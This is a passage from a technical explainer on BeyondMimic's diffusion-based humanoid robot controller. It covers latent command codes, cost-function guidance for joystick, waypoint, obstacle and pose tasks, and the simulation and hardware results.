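where $s$ is a state, $a$ a command and $H$ the number of future steps. The network has learned which commands accompany which movements. If something shifts the predicted states towards a faster walk while noise removal is under way, the network's next estimate will tend to contain the commands of a faster walk. BeyondMimic uses this to bring in the user's goal. The robot only ever executes the commands, so the predicted states are useful to the extent that they match what those commands will actually do. No equation in the model enforces the match, which comes entirely from the training data.

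The idea goes back to Diffuser, which generated states and commands together for tasks learned from a fixed set of recorded data. Liao and colleagues say it wasn't very robust. Its successor, Decision Diffuser, also tried generating both but found the commands too fragile, so it kept only the predicted states and used a second network to work out the command that leads from one state to the next.

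Diffuse-CLoC, published in March 2025, made the combination work for simulated human characters by training on data collected as in *PDP*. According to the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation that also helped fund BeyondMimic, Diffuse-CLoC makes commands steerable by tying them to predicted future states. Xiaoyu Huang, Takara Truong and Koushil Sreenath worked on both Diffuse-CLoC and BeyondMimic. BeyondMimic's second stage uses the Diffuse-CLoC framework, so its main contribution here was making the approach work on a physical humanoid.

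The model inherits a design in which states and commands can have different noise levels. The network may receive a nearly clean state with a command that is still mostly noise, so it can work out where the body should go before it works out how to drive the motors.

### The August 2025 model

Liao and colleagues give these settings for the first version:

| Part of the design | Setting |
|---|---|
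| Past steps the model receives | 4 |
| Future steps it predicts | 16 for states, 8 for commands |
| Network | Transformer with 6 layers and 19.95 million parameters |
| Noise-removal steps | 20 |
| Time to generate a trajectory | About 20 milliseconds |

A transformer is a type of network that learns how relevant each item in a sequence is to the others. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as BeyondMimic's diffusion model, which has to keep a robot upright while it computes.

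Unlike the tracking policies, the diffusion model has no recording to indicate where the robot is in a movement. The past states and commands probably help it infer what the robot is doing and continue the movement smoothly.

The model predicts only sixteen steps ahead. At 50 commands per second, a common rate for such controllers, that is about a third of a second, in which a robot walking at 1 metre per second moves 32 centimetres. This is enough to shape the next stride but not to plan a route across a room. Errors in commands after the eighth step don't count during training. This does little harm, because the robot should have a newer trajectory long before it reaches those commands.

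Each of the 20 noise-removal steps takes about a millisecond on an NVIDIA RTX 4060 laptop graphics card, roughly as long as a tracking policy needs for its whole calculation. The diffusion model ran on a separate computer, in parallel with the program that sends commands to the motors, so the robot could keep moving while it waited for the next trajectory.

### Body positions or joint angles

The team also tested two ways to describe a state. Both include the pelvis's position, velocity and orientation relative to where the robot is now, so a walk north and a walk east are described the same way. For the rest of the body, one lists the angle and speed of every joint, for a total of 67 numbers per step on a G1 with 29 joints. The other lists the position and velocity of every body part in space. With 30 parts, the total is 189 numbers per step, or just over 3,000 for the 16 predicted states.

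The longer list needs a larger network and more computing time. Liao and colleagues nevertheless found it far better in two simulated tests, each run 50 times:

| Description of the state | Walking with pushes | Joystick control |
|---|---|---|
| Body positions | 100% | 80% |
| Joint angles | 72% | 0% |

In the first test, the robot walked for 15 seconds, and once a second the simulator abruptly changed its velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second. In the second, it received commands to go forward, go backward, turn left and turn right, each for three seconds. It failed if it lost its balance or didn't follow the commands.

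Liao and colleagues attribute this to errors in joint angles adding up along a limb. If the model misjudges the hip angle by 2 degrees, a foot 60 centimetres below the hip will be 2.1 centimetres off. The same error at the knee, 30 centimetres above the foot, adds another centimetre if it points the same way. An error of 3 centimetres can make a robot land a step early or catch a toe. A model that predicts the foot's position directly still makes an error, but that error doesn't build up from joint to joint.

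Liao and colleagues suspect that the joint-angle model failed with the joystick because it was already fragile, as its falls in the first test indicate, and steering pushed it further from anything it had trained on. It failed quickly even after they had carefully tuned the steering. The failure can't be due to goals being harder to express in joint angles, because the joystick sets the velocity of the pelvis, which both descriptions contain in the same form.

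With 50 runs per test, gaps this large can't be due to chance. The perfect score may overstate the robot's reliability, though. A run counted as a fall only if the robot's head dropped below 20 centimetres, so a G1 that stumbled onto its knees and stayed there could have passed the walking test. Even if all 50 runs did succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### Compressing the commands

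The August model had trouble moving between very different skills. Liao and colleagues picture each skill as a curve on a surface, with the robot able to switch skills only where two curves cross. Steering can push the model towards another curve, but if that curve is too far away, the model falls back into the skill it was already performing.

In the abstract of the November 2025 revision, Liao and colleagues report "seamless task switching" that now includes agile movements. Their latent diffusion model still generates future states, but instead of raw motor commands it generates *latent codes*, short lists of numbers that represent commands.

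The codes come from a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that train together. The encoder turns a command into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into a command. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a centre $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and training picks a value $z$ at random from that range. The standard training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}=\|a-D(z)\|^2+\kappa\cdot\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+s_i^2-1-\ln s_i^2\right).$$

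The first part penalises the difference between the original command $a$ and the decoder's version, $D(z)$. The second, with weight $\kappa$, penalises codes that are far from zero or have a very narrow spread. The second penalty is 0 for a number with centre 0 and spread 1, 0.8 for centre 1 and spread 0.5, and 6.3 for centre 3 and spread 0.1.

Without the second part, the encoder could give every command its own tiny spot, and the decoder's output would be meaningless in the gaps between them. The penalty draws the codes together into one region. Because training picks values at random from each range, the decoder must also produce nearly the same command for neighbouring codes. Too high a weight on the penalty blurs different commands together, while too low a weight leaves the gaps.

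Researchers who generate animated human movement from text had already used this approach. *Executing Your Commands via Motion Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023) argues for compressing motion data first because the raw data is redundant and noisy, and modelling it directly takes more computation. Its supplement compares a variational autoencoder with a plain one that lacks the second penalty. On the standard measure of how far generated movements differ from real ones, the variational version scored 0.47 and the plain one 5.03. The plain autoencoder was also worse at reproducing movements, with an average joint error of 38.5 millimetres against 14.7. Some of the difference in generation quality may therefore come from poorer compression rather than from gaps between the codes.

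*UniPhys* (2025) uses a design close to BeyondMimic's for simulated characters. According to the *UniPhys* appendix, each frame of its diffusion model consists of a 32-number code for the command and 366 numbers for the state. The code makes up only 8% of each frame, so most of what the model generates is a description of the body.

### The cartwheel test

The BeyondMimic team tested compression on a simulated cartwheel. The later model succeeded in 95% of attempts when it generated latent codes and in 5% when it generated raw commands. Even with only 20 attempts each, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Raw commands were good enough for gentler movement in the August walking tests, so the benefit of compression seems to depend on how demanding the skill is.

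Compression may make it easier to move from one skill to another. The raw commands for a walk and a cartwheel can be far apart, separated by combinations that no tracking policy ever produced. If a partly denoised trajectory falls in that gap, the network has few training examples to guide it and may return to the walk. The variational autoencoder places the codes for both skills in the same region, which shortens the distance between them and makes the codes in between more likely to decode into usable commands. A usable command can still be wrong for the robot's pose at that moment, so the model has to generate the states along with the codes.

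The decoder may also reduce the effect of small errors. When the diffusion model generates raw commands, any remaining error reaches the motors directly. With BeyondMimic's action scale, an error of 0.4 in a command changes the torque by a tenth of the motor's maximum. That might not matter in a walk but could ruin the push-off for a cartwheel. The decoder has learned to give nearly the same command for slightly different codes, so a similar error in a code should have less effect.

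Under the second explanation, the model without codes fails because it can't perform a cartwheel accurately, whether or not it can switch into one from another skill. Starting the robot in the middle of the cartwheel would help to tell the explanations apart. If raw commands still failed there, accuracy would be the main problem, and if they worked, the transition would be.

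## Steering the model toward new tasks with cost functions

Without a goal, BeyondMimic's diffusion model continues the robot's current motion in a way that resembles the model's training data. A walking robot keeps walking, with a speed and direction that depend partly on the random noise the software starts from. To set a task, the user adds a cost function that scores the predicted trajectory. The software uses this score to shift the trajectory while the model is generating it.

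### From Bayes' rule to a cost

Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the model generates trajectory $\tau$ when it has no goal. The user wants trajectories that are likely given a goal $g$, such as "walk at 1 metre per second". Bayes' rule relates the two:

$$p(\tau\mid g)=\frac{p(\tau)\,p(g\mid\tau)}{p(g)}.$$

The factor $p(g\mid\tau)$ is the probability that $\tau$ meets the goal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The next step is to take the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change $\tau$ so that the probability rises fastest. Since $p(g)$ doesn't depend on $\tau$, it drops out:

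$$\nabla_\tau\log p(\tau\mid g)=\nabla_\tau\log p(\tau)+\nabla_\tau\log p(g\mid\tau).$$

The trained network already supplies the first term. At noise level $k$, the gradient of the log-probability equals $-\hat\epsilon/\sqrt{1-m_k}$, where $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's noise estimate. Removing the estimated noise therefore shifts the trajectory towards more probable movements.

The second term has to come from somewhere else. In the original form of classifier guidance, it comes from a second trained network, a classifier that estimates how likely a noisy sample is to belong to the desired category. Liao and colleagues replace the classifier with a formula. They make the probability of meeting the goal fall exponentially with a cost $G$:

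$$p(g\mid\tau)\propto e^{-G(\tau)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\nabla_\tau\log p(g\mid\tau)=-\nabla_\tau G(\tau).$$

A trajectory with a cost of 2 is then treated as about 14% ($e^{-2}$) as likely to meet the goal as one with a cost of 0. Software can follow the sum of the two gradients by removing noise as usual and also moving the trajectory slightly toward lower cost.

A new task needs no retraining because only the cost changes. The network models how a G1 can move, which stays the same from task to task. The August 2025 software calculates the gradient of the cost automatically in every noise-removal step, so the user doesn't have to work it out. A reward in reinforcement learning also scores behaviour, but the policy has to learn by trial and error which commands raise it, whereas BeyondMimic's diffusion model has already learned which commands go with which movements.

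*CAPE* (2025), a paper on keeping robots from hitting things, classes such methods as training-free guidance because the cost is applied while the robot is running and needs no extra labelled examples. It also describes classifier-free guidance, another common approach, which trains the model to generate movements both with and without the goal as an input and then blends the two predictions. This requires running the network twice per noise-removal step, which would roughly double the 20 milliseconds that BeyondMimic's August model needs for each trajectory.

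### The joystick cost and one guided step

For the joystick, the cost is half the squared difference between the predicted and the requested velocity, added up over the predicted steps:

$$G_{\text{joystick}}(\tau)=\tfrac12\sum_{t'}\left\|v_{t'}-v^{*}\right\|^2.$$

Here $v_{t'}$ is the pelvis's predicted horizontal velocity at step $t'$, and $v^{*}$ is the velocity set by the joystick. The gradient with respect to $v_{t'}$ is $v_{t'}-v^{*}$.

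Suppose the robot is walking slowly and the user pushes the stick forward. For one of the predicted steps, guidance works like this:

1. The predicted speed is 0.5 metres per second, and the joystick asks for 1.0.
2. The gradient is $0.5-1.0=-0.5$.
3. With a step size of 0.2, the software changes the speed to $0.5-0.2\times(-0.5)=0.6$ metres per second.
4. The network receives the shifted trajectory and makes its next estimate from it.

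If the network did not change the speed, 20 such steps would bring the speed to 0.99 metres per second. In practice, the network pulls the trajectory towards movements common in its training data, so the result depends on how strong the guidance is.

The joystick cost directly changes only the horizontal velocity of the pelvis. In the August model, that is 32 of the just over 3,000 numbers in the predicted states, two for each of the 16 future steps. The cost doesn't directly change the motor commands or the stride, but the network adjusts both in its next estimate to fit the faster pelvis motion.

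The user therefore doesn't have to specify how the arms should swing or how high the feet should rise. But the model also determines details the user may care about. The joystick formula includes the direction of travel but not the direction the robot faces, so if the user pushes the stick left, the robot could turn left or step sideways. A user who wanted to rule out sidestepping would have to add a cost for heading. The goal-reaching cost in *UniPhys*, the similar model for simulated characters, includes a term for orientation.

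### Stopping at a waypoint

To send the robot to a particular spot, or *waypoint*, a user could penalise its distance from the spot and nothing else. But the robot might then arrive at full speed and overshoot. Liao and colleagues add a penalty on speed that takes over as the robot gets close:

$$G_{\text{waypoint}}(\tau)=\sum_{t'}\left(1-e^{-2d}\right)\left\|p_{t'}-p^{*}\right\|^2+e^{-2d}\left\|v_{t'}\right\|^2.$$

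The predicted position of the pelvis is $p_{t'}$, the waypoint is $p^{*}$, and $d$ is the distance between them in metres. The two weights always add up to 1:

| Distance to the waypoint | Weight on position | Weight on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 m | 0.18 | 0.82 |

It is essential that the software treats $d$ as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. Suppose the robot is 10 centimetres from the waypoint and moving at 1 metre per second. Its cost for that step is 0.82. At the same speed but 20 centimetres away, the cost would be only 0.68, because speed is penalised less there. If the gradient included the change in the weights, it would therefore push the robot away from the waypoint. With the weights fixed, the position term always pulls the robot towards the waypoint and the speed term always slows it down.

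The pull also grows with distance, so a waypoint 10 metres away pulls about five times as hard as one 2 metres away, even though the robot can cover only a fraction of a metre in the predicted third of a second. A user could limit the pull by placing several waypoints along the route or by capping the distance used in the cost.

### Keeping clear of obstacles

The obstacle cost needs a map that gives the distance from any point to the nearest obstacle. This map, called a *signed distance field*, has negative values inside obstacles. In the August tests, an external motion-capture system provided information about the robot's surroundings.

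Liao and colleagues treat each body part as a sphere. Subtracting the sphere's radius from the distance on the map gives the gap $x$ between the body part and the obstacle. If the centre of a hand is 35 centimetres from a pillar and its sphere has a radius of 5 centimetres, the gap is 30 centimetres. A *barrier function* turns the gap into a cost:

$$B(x)=\begin{cases}-\ln x & \text{if } x\ge\delta,\\[4pt]-\ln\delta+\tfrac12\left[\left(\dfrac{x-2\delta}{\delta}\right)^2-1\right] & \text{if } x<\delta.\end{cases}$$

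The total cost adds up $B$ for every body part at every predicted step. With $\delta$ set to 10 centimetres, for example, the values are:

| Gap | Cost | Strength of the push away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 1 |
| 50 cm | 0.69 | 2 |
| 10 cm | 2.30 | 10 |
| Touching | 3.80 | 20 |
| 10 cm inside the obstacle | 6.30 | 30 |

The logarithm alone would make the cost of contact infinite, but it is undefined for a gap of zero or less. Such gaps can occur because a half-finished trajectory is still noisy and may put a hand inside a pillar. The second line of the formula provides a finite cost there and a strong push back out. Because this cost is finite, a large enough competing cost can outweigh it, so the formula does not rule out collisions.

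Because every body part has its own term, the model can avoid an obstacle by pulling in an elbow as well as by changing the robot's path. *Guided Motion Diffusion for Controllable Human Motion Synthesis* (2023), an earlier method for animated people, also used a distance field to steer around obstacles, but with a flat map like a floor plan. According to that paper, costs are practical for this task because suitable data for training a model to take obstacles as an input is hard to get.

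A cost must have a gradient and can only score quantities that the model predicts. BeyondMimic's model predicts the motion of the robot's body, so a cost can use the height of a hand or the speed of the pelvis. The model doesn't predict how a box will slide when the robot pushes it, so a cost for getting the box to the door would have no gradient with respect to the robot's movement unless someone added a model of the box.

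### Adding goals together

If a trajectory's chances of meeting two goals are $e^{-G_1}$ and $e^{-G_2}$, multiplying them gives $e^{-(G_1+G_2)}$, so goals can be combined by adding their costs. Goals for different parts of the body may not interfere at all. The RAI Institute shows Diffuse-CLoC, the framework behind BeyondMimic's second stage, guiding a simulated character's right hand while the rest of the body stays coordinated.

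Goals that concern the same quantity can conflict. In the joystick example, suppose the user adds a second cost of $\tfrac12 v^2$ to make the robot slow down. At 0.5 metres per second, its gradient is +0.5, which cancels the joystick's −0.5, so the speed stays halfway between the requested speed and stopping. If the second cost has half the weight, the total gradient is −0.25 and the speed rises to 0.55. Repeated steps would take it towards 0.67, where the combined cost is lowest.

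Such a compromise can be useless even when the calculation is correct, because a robot walking past a pillar to a door must avoid the pillar completely and also reach the door. *CAPE* notes that two earlier guidance methods left the task out of their guidance, and that the robot failed to finish its task when the guidance dominated. BeyondMimic's user can keep the waypoint cost active while the robot avoids the pillar, but has to choose the weights without a formula for the right ones.

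### Filling in movement between poses

Guidance also works for motion inpainting, which means connecting a few given poses. Liao and colleagues added this task in November 2025. The RAI Institute had already listed it among the abilities of Diffuse-CLoC in simulation.

A cost for it can have the same squared form as the joystick cost:

$$G_{\text{pose}}(\tau)=\sum_{(b,t')\in\mathcal K}\left\|p_{b,t'}-p^{*}_{b,t'}\right\|^2.$$

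The set $\mathcal K$ contains only the body parts and moments the user has specified. If the user wants the right foot at hip height in a quarter of a second, $\mathcal K$ has a single entry. The cost function doesn't constrain anything else, so the network fills in the rest with movement that fits both the target and what the robot has just done. To raise one foot that high, the model will probably shift the robot's weight over the other leg first, because that happened in nearly all the kicks it trained on.

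A target pose has no effect until it comes within the model's horizon. The August model's horizon is a third of a second, so a pose two seconds away would not influence the motion for most of that time, and the robot might arrive on the wrong foot. Users can work around this by adding intermediate poses, but they then have to know more about the movement they want.

Sparse poses also leave the style of the movement to the model, so if BeyondMimic is given three poses from a dance, it probably won't reproduce the original dance between them. Animators face the same problem when they edit an existing performance. *Interactive Generative Motion Editing via Scheduled Inpainting* (2026) says that recent generative methods are impressive at creating new movements from sparse constraints but can't preserve an existing movement while changing part of it.

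### From a walk into a kick and back

网易 reports that the robot can go from walking under joystick control into a roll, a spin-kick or a flip-kick, and then return to walking. The costs above suggest how to do this:

1. While the user steers, only the joystick cost is active.
2. When the user asks for a kick, the software replaces it with a pose cost, using one or more poses from the kick.
3. The model receives the robot's last few states and commands, so it generates a movement that starts from the current stride and leads towards the first pose.
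4. After the kick, the software brings back the joystick cost, and the model generates a way out of the landing and into a walk.

Switching off the joystick cost in the second step makes sense. The pelvis slows down and turns during a spin-kick, so a command to keep moving at 1 metre per second would work against the kick throughout.

The model needs to have learned some movement that connects walking and kicking, or at least movements close enough to link the two, but the user doesn't need a recording of a person who walks at exactly this speed and then kicks. The November model's latent codes seem to make this transition easier.

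### Compared with a separate planner and tracker

*Guided Motion Diffusion for Controllable Human Motion Synthesis* presents a model that generates the positions of an animated body, but not motor commands. To run such a model on a robot, engineers would have to use it as a planner and add a separate policy to track its movements.

Guidance makes a mismatch between the planner and the tracking policy more likely. Suppose the planner predicts a walk at 0.5 metres per second, and the user's cost function pushes it to 1.0. A planner trained only on human motion has learned nothing about the G1's motors or the grip of its feet, so it might reach the new speed with a slightly overlong stride or a foot that slides along the floor. The tracking policy may not be able to reproduce such motions on the robot, although an animated character could perform them. 网易 adds that the tracker's ability limits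 movement quality however good the plan is.

BeyondMimic's training data come from a simulated G1, so $p(\tau)$ steers the motion towards movements that the robot can perform, and it does so in the same noise-removal steps as the cost. With a separate tracker, the planner finishes the plan before the tracker tests whether the robot can follow it.

Combining the two makes a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out, because strong guidance can still make the predicted states differ from those the commands will produce. Keeping them separate also lets engineers inspect the plan before the robot moves, improve one part without retraining the other, and run a fast tracker on the robot while a slower planner runs elsewhere. As of August 2025, Liao and colleagues considered frequent replanning with separate parts promising in simulation but untested in the real world.

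### Compared with MaskedMimic

*MaskedMimic* (2024), a controller from NVIDIA for simulated characters, achieves much of the same flexibility through training. Its developers hid parts of a movement's description, which can include poses, objects and text, and trained the controller to produce the whole movement from what was left. After training, users supply whichever parts they know. NVIDIA's project page shows the controller following paths and joystick commands, handling objects and combining several kinds of instruction.

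The main difference is that MaskedMimic trains with its constraints, so it can learn during training how to respond when a target is awkward or two constraints interact. It also needs no gradient calculations or weights for its goals at run time, which is an advantage when the goal is a joystick command or a target pose.

BeyondMimic's model is trained without goals, so a user can define a new kind of goal afterwards. "Keep every body part 30 centimetres from this pillar" is easy to write as a cost, but MaskedMimic wasn't built to accept it as an input. The user could sometimes translate it into an input MaskedMimic does accept, such as a path around the pillar. That path would keep the pelvis clear but wouldn't make the controller pull in an elbow. The comparison is uneven, because MaskedMimic controls simulated characters and BeyondMimic has to work on a physical robot.

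### How hard to push

*APEX* (2024), a guided diffusion method for two-armed robots, multiplies the gradient of the goal by a single number. When that number is zero, the model generates varied but unsafe movements, and raising it makes the model favour collision-free ones. BeyondMimic's costs need a similar weight.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose that, without a goal, the model generates speeds on a bell curve around 0.5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a weight of $w$ on the joystick cost, Bayes' rule gives a new bell curve with its centre at

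$$v=\frac{25\times0.5+w\,v^{*}}{25+w},$$

where 25 is 1 divided by the square of 0.2. The result depends on both the weight and the request:

| Weight | Centre when the user asks for 1 m/s | Centre when the user asks for 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 225 | 0.95 | 2.75 |

When the user asks for 1 metre per second, a weight of 25 leaves the robot well short. A weight of 225 brings it close, to a speed that about 1% of unguided movements would exceed. But when the user asks for 3 metres per second, even a weight of 25 leads to a speed more than six standard deviations above the usual one. The training data would contain practically no movements that fast, so the network would have to extrapolate to produce the commands.

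*CAPE* describes the same dilemma for collisions. Guidance that is too strong pushes movements outside the training data, while guidance that is too weak doesn't prevent the collision. A user of BeyondMimic therefore doesn't have to retrain the model but still has to tune the guidance weight. Trying a new weight takes seconds, whereas changing a reward means training a policy again for hours.

Changing a cost function's weight cannot give the model a skill it hasn't learned. Liao and colleagues trained the August diffusion model on walking motions, so a cost that favored an upside-down torso would probably have made the robot fall rather than turn a cartwheel.

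### Solutions that gradients miss

A gradient only shows which small change lowers the cost, so following it can leave the robot stuck. Suppose a waypoint is 2 metres ahead, on the far side of a wide wall. The waypoint cost pulls the robot straight forward with a strength of 3.9, and the wall's cost pushes it straight back. If the robot were a single point, the two forces would balance about 25 centimetres from the wall. Neither points sideways, so the robot would stop there. To get around the wall, it would first have to move further from the waypoint, which raises the cost.

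A longer horizon helps if it extends past the end of the wall. *UniPhys* predicts 28 frames for reaching goals, controlling speed and avoiding obstacles, but only 8 for following text commands. It carries out 8 frames before planning again and leaves later frames noisier so they can still change. To plan across a whole room, BeyondMimic's user would need ordinary route-planning software to place waypoints around the wall.

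A narrow pillar causes less trouble, because the random noise usually puts the robot slightly to one side, so the push is partly sideways. But the cost can still be misleading during the early noise-removal steps. The network's estimate is then close to an average of passing on the left and passing on the right, which runs straight into the pillar, so the cost is high even though both real options are safe. An exact calculation would average the goal's probability over all the clean trajectories that the noisy one could become. Scoring a single estimate is an approximation that becomes accurate only as the noise disappears.

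*Optimizing Diffusion Noise* (2024), a paper on animated human motion, presents another method, which searches more widely. It generates a complete movement from random noise, scores it, adjusts the starting noise and repeats. Guidance needs only one run through the noise-removal steps, but this method needs one for every adjustment. At 20 milliseconds per run, 100 adjustments would take BeyondMimic at least two seconds, by which time a robot walking at 1 metre per second would have moved two metres.

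## How the combined model performs on tasks it was not trained for

BeyondMimic's combined model has let users steer a physical G1 by joystick, send it to waypoints and guide it around obstacles, but nearly all the measurements come from simulation. The August 2025 model was trained only on walking, and the November revision added running, acrobatics and inpainting.

| Task | Figures from simulation | Physical robot |
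|---|---|---|
| Joystick walking | 80% of 50 runs succeeded (August); speed error 12.14% (November) | Yes, from August |
| Going from a walk to a run | Speed error 13.65% when running (November) | Yes, in November |
| Waypoints | – | Yes, with motion-capture cameras |
| Obstacle avoidance | – | Yes, with motion-capture cameras |
| Inpainting between poses | – | Yes, according to the paper's abstract |
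| Joystick walk into a roll or kick and back | 95% for a cartwheel (November) | Probably |

The last two rows are the least certain. Frontier's summary says that inpainting transferred to the robot, but its list of what ran on hardware includes only obstacle avoidance and the change from walking to running. 网易 describes the rolls and kicks in a passage about steering the real robot, but doesn't explicitly say that the physical G1 performed them. Neither these accounts nor the August text gives the number of attempts or a success rate for any steered task on the physical robot.

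### Following the joystick

In the August joystick test, the simulated robot failed in 10 of 50 runs. Liao and colleagues counted both falls and missed commands as failures, so the ten could be mostly falls or mostly missed commands. With 50 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89%.

Even an 80% success rate is low for continuous use. A minute of similar steering contains five of these 12-second sequences. If failures are independent, the robot completes all five only about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx0.33$).

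In simulations for the November revision, Liao and colleagues found that the robot's speed differed from the requested speed by 12.14% for walking and 13.65% for running. The walking error would be about 12 centimetres per second at a requested speed of 1 metre per second, and the running error would be about 41 centimetres per second at 3 metres per second. These figures can't be compared with the August success rate, because a robot can match the requested speed well until it falls.

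The practical effect of the 12% error depends on the kind of error. Guidance balances the request against the training data, so part of the error may be a steady shortfall. A person with a joystick corrects for this by pushing the stick further. If the whole error were a shortfall, a program that commands 1 metre per second for ten seconds would leave the robot 1.2 metres short. But some of the 12% could be harmless variation, depending on how the team averaged the speed, because the pelvis speeds up and slows down within every step, even in a perfect walk.

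The change from walking to running is more impressive than it looks from the error figures. In running, both feet leave the ground between steps, which never happens in walking, so the robot can't start running just by moving its legs faster. The joystick cost has no term for this, so the model has to generate the first liftoff itself.

### Outside help with waypoints and obstacles

Stopping at a waypoint requires the robot's position in the room, and avoiding a pillar also requires the pillar's position. In the August experiments, motion-capture cameras around the room supplied both, and Liao and colleagues also used them to improve the estimate of the robot's own state. The November revision still used motion capture for the waypoint and obstacle runs, according to Frontier.

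The runs therefore test whether the model can move the robot correctly with an accurate map, but not whether the robot can make that map itself. If the robot's position estimate drifted by half a metre, the obstacle cost would steer it away from the wrong spot, and it might walk into the pillar. The G1 carries a depth camera and a LiDAR that could replace the outside cameras, but they can't detect what is behind an object, and processing their data takes time.

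Joystick control needs less information because its cost function uses only the robot's speed. Frontier mentions cameras only for waypoints and obstacles, so the November joystick runs may have worked without cameras.

The August model also ran on a separate computer with a laptop graphics card. For the journal version, 网易 reports that the software for both stages needs only an ordinary processor and a mobile graphics chip of moderate power, but doesn't say whether the chip was on the robot. A "mobile" chip is usually one made for laptops, like the one used in August, so the team may well have kept the separate computer. Using a separate computer matters little in a laboratory, but outdoors the robot would depend on a wireless link or a cable.

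Frontier's details come from the November preprint, so the journal team could have removed the cameras later, but nothing in 网易's account suggests that it did.

### Poses and acrobatics

For inpainting, a useful measure would be how far the robot's actual pose is from each requested pose at the requested time, along with how often the robot falls on the way. Without these figures, it's hard to tell whether the robot reaches the requested poses or only comes near them.

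There is a little more evidence for the switches into acrobatics. The roll, spin-kick and flip-kick that 网易 mentions each begin and end in a walk, for six transitions in total. The simulated cartwheel result suggests about one failure in twenty, but a physical G1 has worse state estimates and a less predictable floor.

Diffuse-CLoC, BeyondMimic's predecessor, went further on some tasks, but only in simulation. The RAI Institute shows the Diffuse-CLoC character touching a ball that moves somewhere else after each touch, running and jumping over obstacles, and jumping between platforms. In one continuous run, it follows a path, jumps across platforms and reaches a waypoint behind a set of barriers. A simulated character can start again if it misses a platform. None of the steered tasks that Frontier and 网易 list for the G1 involves landing on a raised surface.

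### What "unseen" means

BeyondMimic's combined model trains without any goals, including joystick commands, waypoints, obstacle maps and target poses, so the tasks that use them are all unseen in that sense. The order of movements can also be new. A user can ask for a spin-kick during a walk even if no performer did the two in succession.

The combined model performs new tasks using movements it learned from simulated robots that were following human recordings. Steering selects, adjusts and joins these movements, so the results may differ slightly from what the model learned. For example, a walk at 1 metre per second may fall between two recorded speeds, and a step around a pillar may be a little wider than any in the data.

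The difference between the versions also suggests that the model's abilities depend on the skills in its training data. The August model was trained only on walking. Its reported tasks involved only walking, and no cost function produced a kick. Running and kicking came with the later model, after the team had trained it on a wider range of skills. The team also changed how the model represents commands, so the new abilities can't be attributed to the data alone.

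A harder test would be a movement missing from the data. Suppose the robot can reach its waypoint only by putting both hands on top of a waist-high wall and vaulting over it. Unitree's recordings include jumps, and cartwheels in which the hands carry weight on the floor, but suppose that no performer pushed off from anything at waist height.

Bayes' rule shows the difficulty, since a cost of $G$ weights a movement's unguided probability by $e^{-G}$. Say that the unguided model gives stopping at the wall a probability of one in a hundred and a vault one in a billion. For the vault to become equally likely, its cost would have to be lower by

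$$\ln\frac{10^{-2}}{10^{-9}}=\ln 10^{7}\approx 16.$$

A user could easily write a cost with a difference of 16, but the network would then have to produce motor commands for movements it was never trained on, including how hard the arms must push and how the legs should swing over while they do. The robot would probably stop at the wall or fall against it. Adding a target pose on top of the wall would specify where the body should be, but it wouldn't supply the motor commands to get there.

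The team could measure this limit more safely by removing all backward walking from the data, retraining the model and pulling the joystick back. If the robot still walked backward, steering would be doing more than recombining recorded movements. The August text reports no such experiment.

### Errors that feed on themselves

Liao and colleagues list five kinds of failure in the November revision. The first starts with an error in the robot's estimate of its own state. The combined model continues from the robot's last few estimated states, so if those are wrong, it continues a movement the robot isn't making.

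Suppose the joystick is set to 1.0 metres per second and the robot walks at 0.8, but the software estimates its speed as 1.0. Guidance then has nothing to correct, and the robot stays too slow. The network also receives a pelvis speed of 1.0 together with leg movements that match 0.8. It may respond with a long step to catch up with the pelvis, even though the pelvis isn't moving ahead of the legs, and that step becomes part of the next input.

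Errors in the state estimate affect a tracking policy less because the recording it follows doesn't depend on the estimate. The team can also train the policy without the inputs for position and speed across the floor. The combined model has no recording to follow, and its state description in the August version includes the pelvis's position and velocity.

The estimate also tends to fail when the robot makes unexpected contact with the ground, which Liao and colleagues saw during some of the August model's attempts to recover. If a stumbling robot catches itself on a knee, the software's estimate of its speed may be wrong just when the model needs it to regain balance.

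### A view of 0.64 seconds

The November model predicts 0.64 seconds ahead, about twice as far as the August model if that one ran at 50 steps per second. In that time, the robot covers 64 centimetres walking at 1 metre per second, or 1.9 metres running at 3 metres per second.

The prediction is short even for stopping. A robot that brakes evenly from 3 metres per second to a standstill over one second travels 1.5 metres, and the prediction made when braking begins ends before the robot has stopped. Similarly, if a jump has a 0.3-second push-off and a 0.5-second flight, the landing is 0.8 seconds away when the push-off begins, which is beyond the end of the prediction. A penalty for missing a particular mat therefore can't affect the first part of the push, which helps determine where the robot lands. The robot can still land safely, because take-offs in the training data lead to landings,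 but the user has little control over where.

Longer tasks need a separate planner. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used GPT Astra, a model that processes images and text, to choose and order ready-made skills such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The skills control the movement, so no motor controller has to predict a whole trip across a kitchen. The system also stores images of places it has seen, so a G1 could fetch medicine that was out of view. Three of BeyondMimic's researchers, Truong, Tevet and Liu, worked on *HomeBody*.

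### Stumbling at the start and the end

The robot also tends to stumble when a motion begins or ends, probably because the recordings contain few examples of either. In a three-minute recording, the first and last seconds together make up about 1% of the time. Dancers also pause partway through, but they are usually about to continue and may already have shifted their weight for the next step.

The model also has little information about which movement should come next when the robot is standing still. In mid-stride, the positions of the legs largely determine the next movement. A standing robot could step off with either foot, crouch or stay where it is, and its last few states look almost the same in each case.

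Araújo and colleagues found that BeyondMimic's tracking stage could fail when the robot couldn't safely reach the first recorded pose from its default stance. The combined model could have the same problem when a user asks for a kick and the robot first has to get into position.

### Coarse goals and fine ones

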